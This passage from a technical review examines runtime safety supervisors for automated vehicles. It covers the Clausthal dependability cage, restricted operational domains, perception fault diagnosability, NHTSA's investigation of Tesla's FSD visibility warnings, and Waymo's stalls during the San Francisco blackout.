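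The alarm then goes to the remote centre, where the operator sees live camera and lidar data. If a rubbish bin is narrowing the road, the operator can switch the van to a limited mode, in which it drives more slowly with a smaller safe zone. The operator watches the van pass the bin and shares responsibility for the van's safety. If a person is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits until the road is clear. If leaves are covering the camera, the operator asks the delivery worker to remove them.

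The group calls this stepwise transfer of responsibility "graceful degradation". Only a human can release the emergency stop, so after a false alarm the van stands still until somebody responds. This could overload the centre if many vans stopped at once.

*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) explains how the van switches between modes. The switching logic is a state machine, which a model checker can verify much as SPIN checked the KTH safe-stop supervisor. The safety argument assumes negligible delays between the van and the remote centre, and between the sensors and the driving software. If the connection is slow, an operator who sees a child step in front of a van in limited mode might press the stop button too late.

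The researchers first tested the system in a laboratory with a one-eighth-scale model car, on a track made of one-metre mats. An eight-step delivery route included the bin, the person with the ball and the leaves. They then tested parts of the route with PLUTO, a full-size electric vehicle, on a test track in Braunschweig. In one test they drove it towards a stationary object, and in another they put a translucent bag over the camera. The cage responded correctly each time.

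The two papers appear to describe the same obstacle tests but give different figures. According to the 2025 paper, PLUTO drove at 5 to 20 metres per second and the cage requested an emergency stop 1 metre before impact. Those figures can't be right if the vehicle avoided the object, because stopping from even 5 metres per second within 1 metre takes a deceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide. The figures in the 2023 paper are much more plausible, with speeds of about 5 to 20 kilometres per hour and a full stop at least 1 metre before the obstacle.

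PLUTO also drove several laps without stopping unnecessarily. But the team had adjusted the safe zone and the lidar filter until the vehicle behaved well in these tests, so the results show only that the system can work at low speed on that track. The researchers call their evaluation qualitative and give no rates for missed obstacles or false alarms. They planned to add moving obstacles and the situation monitor.

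*Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Last-Mile Delivery Vehicles in Urban-like Environment* (2024) applies the same combination of cage and remote centre to another delivery vehicle, which works with a small delivery robot.

### From traffic situations to images

The group's newest version, described in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), again has a second monitor. The situation monitor is now an "anomaly monitor", which uses autoencoders and similar networks to look for unfamiliar objects or behaviour in camera images. It no longer needs a correct list of vehicles, but it has the weaknesses of other image monitors, including SMIRK's.

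The rule monitor becomes a "function monitor", which compares the outputs of several perception networks inside the safe zone. The design excludes a network that disagrees with the majority. If the anomaly monitor raises an alarm, the car is supposed to switch to simpler lidar software that recognises objects by their shape and size.

The researchers tested each monitor separately with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they put a poster of a car on a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network saw no vehicle, and this disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The test used only two networks, so it could not show whether majority voting would identify the wrong one.

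In the second test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. This position was new to the anomaly monitor, so it stopped the car and recorded the scene. After the team retrained the perception network on the recording, the monitor no longer raised an alarm. Aslam and colleagues present this as an example of the system learning from experience. But without the alarm, the person's safety depends on the retrained network and the car's ordinary planning software, and the team has not measured how reliably these detect and avoid people lying in the road. The team has also not yet tested the switch to the simpler lidar software.

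## Two ways to handle the many combinations of degradations

The switch to simpler lidar software in the newest Clausthal design suits a car whose camera networks have become unreliable. It would not help a car with a dirty lidar or weak brakes. Each kind of degradation, and each combination, may need its own response.

### Counting the states

Suppose a car has 30 parts that matter for safety, including sensors, computers, brakes and power supplies, and each is either sound or degraded. The car then has 2³⁰ possible states, about 1.07 billion. Testing one state every second would take 34 years.

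Most of these states seem unlikely because they involve many simultaneous faults. If engineers consider at most two degraded parts at a time, there is one state with none, 30 with one and 435 with two, or 466 in total. Allowing a third degraded part adds 4,060 states, for a total of 4,526. An engineering team could work through either set of states.

But a camera with a few dead pixels doesn't need the same response as one that has gone dark. The surroundings matter too, because a car can manage without a side radar more easily on an empty motorway than at a busy junction. The count grows quickly if each part has three levels of degradation, and again if engineers distinguish five kinds of weather and four types of road:

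| What the engineers distinguish | At most two parts degraded | At most three | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound or degraded | 466 | 4,526 | 1.07 billion |
| Three levels of degradation | 4,006 | 113,626 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Three levels, weather and road type | 80,120 | 2.3 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The smaller counts also depend on parts degrading independently. If they do, and each part is degraded 0.1% of the time, three or more are degraded together for only about 14 seconds in every thousand hours. But one cause can degrade many parts at once. If spray from muddy roads covers six sensors for one hour in every thousand, the car spends about 250 times as long in states that the engineers left out. A fault in a shared power supply can likewise degrade several computers at once.

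Engineers can partly correct the count by treating each shared cause as an extra part. Adding ten shared causes brings the list to 40 entries, which gives 821 states with at most two entries active. This works for a power supply that always feeds the same computers. Dirt is harder to handle this way because it can cover a different set of sensors each time, and 12 outside sensors that are each clean or dirty have 4,096 combinations. The list also omits any cause that nobody has thought of.

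Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, agree that the vast number of possible degradations makes a supervisor difficult to build, but they still consider supervision the only way to adapt a car to these degradations.

### Restricted operational domains

Engineers can avoid listing every state by grouping degradations according to what the car can still do. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving a degraded car a restricted operational domain, the part of its ODD in which it can still drive safely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the 2018 paper in which a sensor failure shortens the car's detection range. The car can no longer drive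 everywhere in its ODD, but it can continue within narrower limits and may still finish its trip.

*Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's thesis at the University of Waterloo, describes an approach meant to keep as much of the car's function as possible after a failure. The car stores a description of its ODD and changes that description while driving to match its current capabilities. Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept.

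Krzysztof Czarnecki, a co-author of the 2018 paper, lists the design's components in a set of slides. A health monitor checks the car's systems, and a manager sets the restricted domain to match what still works. Another monitor compares that domain with the car's surroundings, and a supervisor reconfigures the car when necessary.

The saving comes from mapping degradations to lost capabilities, and capabilities to limits. These mappings are illustrative:

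| Degradation | Lost capability | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty, misaligned or dead side radar | Early detection of traffic from the side | Lower speed near junctions, no lane changes to that side |
| Worn brake pads, overheated brakes or a wet road | Hard braking | Lower top speed or larger following distance |
| Failed headlamp or scratched camera lens | Detection of unlit objects at night | No unlit roads after dark |

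If the supervisor chooses among five top speeds and either allows or forbids left lane changes, right lane changes and night driving, it has 40 possible responses (5 × 2 × 2 × 2). Adding a part to the car increases the number of degradation states but doesn't necessarily add a response. The same responses can handle weather, since a wet road and worn brake pads both reduce braking.

*Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), similarly suggests that a car with a weakened brake should either lower its top speed or keep a larger distance from other traffic. These two limits protect against different dangers. Suppose a car is following another at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), takes half a second to react, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, like the car in front. It needs a gap of 10 metres to avoid a collision if the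 car in front brakes fully. If its own braking falls to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 43 metres. The larger gap restores safety behind a moving car, but the car has to slow down to be able to stop for a lorry standing beyond a bend.

Some degradations need no new limit because the car has capability to spare. In an example from Mut's slides, the car can produce up to 3 kilonewtons of braking force and its ODD covers forces up to 2 kilonewtons. By that logic, a fault that left the car with 2.5 kilonewtons would not need a new limit.

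### A lost side radar and a weakened brake

Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* follows the same rule as Perception Simplex, that a car must be able to stop within the distance it can perceive. The rule makes it possible to work out what happens when a sensor and a brake degrade together.

Suppose a car on a country road is approaching a side road hidden by a hedge. With its side radar, it can detect a vehicle pulling out when it is still 60 metres from the junction. Without the radar it relies on a camera, which detects the vehicle only at 30 metres. The car takes half a second to react. Its sound brakes slow it at 6 metres per second squared, and its weakened brakes at 3. The speed formula used for Perception Simplex then gives these limits:

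| State of the car | Detection distance | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 m | 6 m/s² | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) |
| Side radar lost | 30 m | 6 m/s² | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
| Brake weakened | 60 m | 3 m/s² | 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Both | 30 m | 3 m/s² | 12.0 m/s (43 km/h) |

If the engineers wrote a separate limit for each fault, the supervisor would cap the speed at 58 km/h for the radar fault and 63 km/h for the brake fault. When both faults occurred, it would apply the stricter limit of 58 km/h. At that speed, the car would need 52 metres to stop but have only 30, so it would hit the other vehicle at about 41 km/h. Each limit is correct only if the other part is working properly.

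The supervisor avoids this error if it first works out the car's detection distance and braking, then calculates one speed from both. This is a strong reason to map faults to capabilities before setting limits. Engineers can then check the formula once, rather than every pair of faults that might affect it.

Faults can also interact earlier, when the supervisor calculates a capability. If only the camera fails, the radar still detects the other vehicle at 60 metres, and if only the radar fails, the camera detects it at 30 metres. If both fail, the car detects nothing, but a supervisor that took the lower of these two distances would still use 30 metres. The supervisor has to calculate the detection distance from the sensors that still work.

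Limits on manoeuvres can conflict as well. A car with weak brakes may need to swerve around an obstacle, but without a side radar it can't check whether the next lane is free.

Even when the speed limit for a degraded car is correct, the car takes time to slow down to it. If the radar fails at 86 km/h and the car slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about four seconds and 78 metres to reach 58 km/h. If the junction is closer than that, the car arrives too fast. Either the supervisor has to brake harder, or the car has to drive slowly enough near hidden junctions, even with no faults, that it can still slow down in time if the radar suddenly fails.

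*Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a learned controller that continuously adjusts speed to keep the braking distance within the sensors' range. Guo reports better safety margins and efficiency across a range of driving scenarios. Such a controller may adjust speed more smoothly than a short list of limits, but, as in Simplex, a supervisor would still need a fixed formula to cap the speed the controller chooses.

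Engineers also have to decide which conditions the restricted domain should describe. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts from hazards. Its example is an automated parking system hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object. Engineers trace the hazard back through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could cause it, and include the operating conditions that contribute to it. They then set limits on those conditions and refine the limits with data from operation. This keeps the description short but, like the labels in the Clausthal cage, can leave out something that matters.

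### When no restricted domain is good enough

If Mut and colleagues' system can't find a suitable domain, for instance because 43 km/h is too slow for a motorway, the car may have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. No single manoeuvre is enough for every fault. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to cope with different degradations. For example, a car might leave at the next exit if it can, otherwise stop on the hard shoulder, and stop in its lane only if it can do neither.

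*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) draws a related distinction between faults after which the car must keep driving and faults after which it only has to stop. Continuing to drive requires much more working equipment. A car that is allowed to stop in its lane needs little more than brakes, while one that has to reach the next exit also needs steering, lane positions and some view of the traffic.

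Brettin and colleagues reverse the approach for cars that a remote operator can drive. If the radio connection fails while an operator is guiding a car through roadworks that its ADS can't handle, the ADS may not be able to stop the car safely, because it is already outside its ODD. The researchers would give the car a dedicated system for minimal risk manoeuvres and let it drive only where that system can perform them. Unlike the limits in the Waterloo design, which depend on what still works after a failure, these limits apply from the start, so the car is already within them when the connection fails.

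This simplifies the safety argument but restricts the car even when it has no faults. If the car on the country road always had to be ready for both faults, it would have to pass the hidden junction at 43 km/h. Permanent limits make sense for a radio connection, which depends on masts and networks outside the manufacturer's control. They are harder to justify for a fault that occurs once in several years.

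### Inferring which sensor is wrong

A restricted domain protects the car only if the supervisor correctly identifies which capabilities the car has lost. Even a single degradation can be difficult to detect, and US regulators are investigating how well Tesla's cars detect reduced camera visibility. A failed radar is easy to detect because its data stops, but a camera network that misses a deer reports no fault, so the supervisor has to infer the error from other evidence.

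*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a 1960s theory about computers that test one another. It represents the parts of a perception system as points in a graph, with a line wherever one part can check another. The supervisor collects the test results and looks for a set of faulty parts that would explain them.

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar cover the same stretch of road, and the supervisor compares every pair. The results depend on which sensors are wrong:

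| Sensors in error | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Lidar and radar, with the same error | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| All three, with the same error | Agree | Agree | Agree |

The supervisor can always identify a faulty sensor from the results if at most one sensor is wrong. If two can be wrong, a faulty camera produces the same pattern as a lidar and radar that share an error. Diagnosability is the largest number of simultaneous faults that the supervisor can always identify, so this system has a diagnosability of one.

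In general, identifying any t faults among n parts requires

n ≥ 2t + 1

so two faults require at least five parts and three require seven. Otherwise, the faulty parts could be as numerous as the sound ones and agree among themselves. At least t other parts must also test each part, and the tests have to be spread widely enough across the system. Antonante and colleagues give the example of five processors in a ring, each of which tests only the next. Five would be enough to identify two faults, but each processor has only one tester, so the ring can guarantee to identify only one.

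This condition is hard to meet because cars rarely have five independent ways of detecting the same object, and a second camera of the same type shares most of the first one's weaknesses.

Probabilities can help where the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the camera is wrong in 1 scene in 100, and the lidar and radar are each wrong in 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a camera error is at least 10,000 times as likely as a shared error in the other two. But if the lidar and radar are mounted on the same bumper, and a knock misaligns both in 1 scene in 1,000, a camera error is only about ten times as likely as a shared one. Shared causes therefore weaken both the diagnosis and the count of states.

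### Eighteen tests on Apollo

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) developed the theory further and tested it in simulation on version 7 of Apollo. They monitored the camera, lidar and radar obstacle detectors and the fusion stage that combines their results. Each of these four components could miss or falsely detect an obstacle, misplace it by more than 2.5 metres, or misclassify it. With a general fault for each component, that made 16 possible faults and so 65,536 combinations.

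The supervisor ran 18 tests, three for each pair of components, which separately compared the number, positions and types of obstacles. These tests are simple and can miss errors. For example, if the camera misses a real car but reports a false one elsewhere, its obstacle count still matches the lidar's, although the position test may reveal the error.

This system's diagnosability depends on how reliable the tests are. If a test always fails when either component is wrong, the supervisor can identify up to five simultaneous faults. If a test can pass when both are wrong, the number falls to three. If it can pass when only one is wrong, the number is zero. The researchers describe this last kind of test as the easiest to build, and assumed it for the version of their method that looks for the smallest set of faults. Five faults can also be fewer than five separate problems, because a camera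 that misses a deer counts as two faults, one in its output and one in the component itself.

The most accurate method in the experiments was a factor graph, a model that combines the test results with learned estimates of how common each fault is and how reliable each test is. The experiments also included two simpler rules. When two components disagree, one rule marks the component ranked less reliable as faulty, and the other marks both.

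They used ten difficult scenarios, including a hidden pedestrian, an overturned lorry and two turkeys in the road, at different times of day and in different weather. The results come from 165 test samples:

| Method | Correct labels for outputs | Correct labels for components | Correct labels overall | Correctly decides whether anything is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% | 76.7% |
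| Reliability ranking | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Mark both as faulty | 89.1% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The paper's text gives 96.7% as the overall accuracy, but the detailed results show that this figure applies only to outputs. Overall, the factor graph was more accurate than the reliability ranking by less than one percentage point, or about 24 labels out of 2,640. Samples taken every 0.3 seconds from ten scenarios are not independent, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

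Overall accuracy hides missed faults here, just as it hides a supervisor's missed interventions. The researchers report that the factor graph found 67% of the faults present and that 85% of the faults it reported were real. It missed about a third of the faults, too many for a supervisor that has to choose the right limits.

The simple rules were better at detecting whether anything was wrong at all, because they raise an alarm whenever any test fails, while the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. A supervisor could use both, slowing the car slightly as soon as a test fails and then using the factor graph to choose a more specific limit. The factor graph took less than a millisecond on average, so the delay would be negligible.

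In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the supervisor raised the alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h) and needed only 1.4 seconds to brake to a stop. But the deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and for a few metres both the camera and the lidar missed it. Both sensors' outputs showed a clear road, so the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

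A supervisor that lifted its speed limit as soon as the alarm stopped would have let the car speed up towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to have vanished. A simpler precaution would be to keep the limit for several seconds after the last failed test.

The researchers repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather. The alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and they reported no false alarms. These results are encouraging, but ten runs with a real deer are little evidence of how often false alarms would occur in hours of ordinary driving. The researchers planned to test the method on real driving data and left the car's response to each fault for future work.

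### Proving that a group can share one response

Restricted domains can supply the missing response, and they also make diagnosis easier. The supervisor doesn't need to identify the faulty part if one limit is safe under every plausible explanation. Suppose the camera and the side radar disagree about a vehicle at the hidden junction, and no other sensor covers it, so the supervisor can't tell which is wrong. The car can rely only on the camera's 30 metres if the radar is wrong, but it still has the radar's 60 if the camera is wrong. A limit of 58 km/h is safe in both cases, provided that the car also treats the reported vehicle as real until it has better information. However, the car slows unnecessarily whenever the camera is the faulty sensor.

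Grouping faults this way reduces the number of responses, but engineers still have to show that each response is safe for every state in its group. For example, a dead side radar and a dirty one might both belong to the group with 30 metres of detection distance. The dead radar produces no data, but the dirty one may report vehicles in the wrong place, and the fusion stage may combine those reports with good data from the camera. A speed limit that is safe with the dead radar could then be unsafe with the dirty one. Engineers can remove this difference by having the supervisor disconnect a degraded radar. That discards any useful data the radar still produces, but it makes it much easier to show that one response is safe for the whole group.

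A single detection distance can also hide important differences. Czarnecki gives the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 10 metres, with a delay of at most half a second and a miss rate of at most one in a billion. A camera with a scratched lens may still have that range but miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and a few comparisons with other sensors during a trip can't measure a miss rate that low.

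Testing can provide some evidence about a group. If engineers pick 300 of its states at random and the car drives safely in all of them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group's states are unsafe. But in a group of ten million states, 1% is 100,000, and those could include the states that occur most often, such as the pattern of dirt that collects on every car in winter. Engineers would do better to pick states in proportion to how often they occur and to add tests for shared causes.

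Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren expect restricted domains to make a degraded car considerably more useful. But they warn that the domains are hard to design because there are so many parameters, and that they need revising whenever the ODD or the car's architecture changes.

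## Tesla's degradation detection system under federal investigation

A lower speed limit protects a car in fog only if the software recognises the fog in time. Tesla's cars have a supervisor that is meant to detect when the cameras no longer give a usable view of the road and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. New and existing cars received the system as a software update.

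Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses input from the cameras to steer, accelerate and brake. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system like SMIRK, not an ADS. Its fallback is the human driver, rather than a safe-stop planner or a remote operator. A correct warning is useless if it comes too late for the driver to act, so the number of seconds of warning matters most.

### Nine crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 of FSD in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian.

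NHTSA first asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the alleged defect to the supervisor, which it suspects of failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. "Degraded" here includes a working camera whose view is obscured by fog.

NHTSA closed its evaluation with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the alert was late or absent, and FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If NHTSA is right, this was a common-cause failure, because the same poor images caused both the obstacle detection and the supervisor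 to fail.

The same day, NHTSA opened a more detailed investigation, called an engineering analysis (EA26002). It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first investigation. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

Nine crashes can't show how often the supervisor fails, because there is no crash to report when a warning works. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would at least let the agency calculate a crash rate.

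The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA began a separate audit of numerous Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crash.

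Outsiders have even less information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe further deaths and ask how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Their article covers Tesla crashes in general and is not a finding in the visibility case.

### From fog bank to disengagement

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is a legal demand, but engineers could also use it as a specification for a visibility monitor. It asks which conditions the system recognises while staying engaged, which make it disengage, and which it can't recognise at all. For the conditions that make it disengage, NHTSA wants to know how much time passes:

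- from the moment the fog, glare or dust comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a fog bank, the alert immediately follows the decision, and the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The times below are illustrative.

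| Step | Time | Distance covered | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog comes into view, system recognises it | 1 s | 30 m | 30 m |
| System decides to disengage and alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m | 45 m |
| Driver reacts and starts to brake | 2.5 s | 75 m | 120 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 5 s | 75 m | 195 m |

The car needs 195 metres in total, and it travels as far while the driver reacts as it does while braking. The system could save some distance by alerting the driver as soon as it detects the fog, before it decides whether to disengage. This may be why NHTSA measures the time to the alert from first detection rather than from the decision.

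The table can also be turned into a minimum warning time. If the driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes from speed v with deceleration a, the alert must come at least

T = t + v/(2a)

seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle at its current speed. In the example, T is 2.5 + 30/12, or 5 seconds. A later alert leaves much less room:

| Alert before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
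| 5 seconds | Car stops in time |
| 4 seconds | 68 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 97 km/h |
| 2.5 seconds or less | 108 km/h |

If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady 20 metres per second, only the difference in speed matters, and about 3.3 seconds is enough. But an alert immediately before impact is too late in either case.

The time between alert and disengagement matters because nobody is steering if FSD disengages before the driver reacts. If FSD disengaged one second after the alert, the car would travel another 45 metres before the driver in the example reacted. NHTSA counts any crash in which FSD was engaged during the 15 seconds before impact, so the investigation still includes crashes where FSD disengaged at the last moment.

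NHTSA also asks whether the car slows, brakes or steers before it disengages. If the car slowed gently, at 2 metres per second squared, while the driver was reacting, it would stop 121 metres after the alert instead of 150.

The reaction time is the most uncertain of these figures, since it depends on how attentive the driver is and how noticeable the alert is. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of its effect on drivers. If a driver took two seconds longer to notice a silent yellow message, the car would travel another 60 metres.

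Investigators also asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. With those distances, anyone could use the speed formula from Perception Simplex to calculate the car's maximum safe speed in each condition.

### Detecting poor visibility from the camera image

NHTSA asks how Tesla's system identifies an obscured view, and gives confidence scores and sensor status monitoring as examples. Both methods can miss an obscured view. Status monitoring would report a camera as healthy in fog if the camera itself was working. A confidence score usually belongs to an object that the network has detected, so if the network misses a stopped lorry, there may be no low score to trigger a warning.

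The supervisor can also look for signs of poor visibility in the image. In uniform fog, an object's contrast with its background falls exponentially with distance. If 5% of the contrast remains at 100 metres, about 22% remains at 50 metres. Software could therefore estimate visibility from how quickly lane markings fade with distance. But worn markings also look faint, and a uniform grey patch could be an empty road or the back of a grey lorry.

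Overexposed pixels from glare are easy to find but often harmless. The low sun appears in the image on many clear evenings, and drivers would soon ignore a system that warned them every time. The danger depends on whether the overexposed area hides a vehicle.

Tesla appears to use learned classifiers to detect degradation. In its letter, NHTSA names two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for their training data, thresholds, and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks how many examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust. A monitor trained on few examples of airborne dust could easily miss it, even if it performed well on the rest of its test data.

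NHTSA also asked about changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. It wants to know whether these changes also caused more missed detections. It has not found that they did, but the counts it requested would help answer the question.

### What a radar would add

Radar works much better than a camera in fog and dust, and sunlight doesn't dazzle it. If a radar detected a vehicle 100 metres ahead that was missing from the cameras' list of obstacles, the supervisor could raise an alarm without assessing the image. This would address the crashes in which FSD lost or never detected the vehicle in front.

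If the two sensors disagreed, the supervisor could alert the driver and slow the car gently, regardless of which one was wrong. This would cause more false alarms, since radar can misidentify an echo from a bridge or road sign as an obstacle.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar makes the car less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor disputed this at the time and pointed to radars already available.

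Musk's objection is strongest when software merges radar and camera data into one picture of the road, because a false radar echo can then make the car brake unnecessarily. The objection is weaker for a separate radar that only checks the cameras, because a false echo would still produce a false warning but wouldn't affect how FSD interprets the road.

NHTSA has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency says appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss. That may be right, but Electrek hasn't seen the document, and the title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

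### Tesla's account

Tesla's general defence is that the driver remains responsible. It has argued to regulators and courts that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, a news report about a separate FSD investigation.

Without an alert, a driver with a clear view of the road may not realise that the sun has dazzled a camera, though an attentive driver can notice fog. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may have been unaware of conditions that impaired FSD, or of their responsibility to intervene. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) had already raised the possibility that drivers didn't know they were responsible for choosing the ODD, and so for judging whether the weather was suitable.

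Tesla's publicity may have added to the confusion. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Inattentive drivers are also a known problem with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In an earlier analysis, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and discussed the danger of a driver who isn't paying attention when Autopilot encounters something it can't handle.

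Fog impairs the driver's view as well as the cameras'. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk told investors that cameras with neural networks would have the same strengths and weaknesses as human eyes and brains. If so, the driver is likely to be least reliable as a fallback just when one is needed. The driver can still slow down, but only if the alert comes early enough.

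Tesla has also updated the degradation detection system, starting work on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though "affected" doesn't necessarily mean "prevented". With only nine crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such failures that the update might affect runs from about 7% to 70%, even if the crashes were a random sample.

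NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about the updated system as well as the original. As of March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call on which Tesla said it had developed a breakthrough "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network uses the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed image. This could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it couldn't recover detail where the sensor was saturated. It also wouldn't help much in dense fog or dust, where little light from the vehicle ahead reaches the camera.

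NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that have the capability. It has also asked whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its vision failsafes because of photon counting. This question is important for any supervisor that uses the same images as the nominal channel, because a change to the images can alter which ones the supervisor rejects. Engineers need to test the supervisor again after such a change, even if they haven't changed its code.

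Tesla (2025) still described its approach to autonomy as a camera-only architecture in its results for the second quarter of 2025, which also announced the launch of its Robotaxi service in Austin. A car with no driver to warn has to respond to poor visibility by itself, for example by slowing down or stopping.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the radar document, photon counting and false detections, but not for the warning times. By early December, neither Tesla nor NHTSA appeared to have published the answers, and there was no sign of a recall or a final finding. Electrek describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall, so the investigation could still end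 without a recall.

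## Waymo's blackout stalls and Uber's delayed braking

NHTSA suspects that Tesla's supervisor raises its alarm too late. Even a timely alarm is little use if the response to it is dangerous. In San Francisco in 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped and sent requests for help, blocking an ambulance and fire crews while they waited for a response. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second, as its engineers had designed it to do.

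### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and it waits until it gets a reply. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants respond to requests from the software, which can reject their advice, and that they don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

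This fallback usually works. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) described how the problem developed:

- From noon, the cars met dark signals without notable difficulty.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed down.
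- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or recalling them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to be the number of stops rather than cars.

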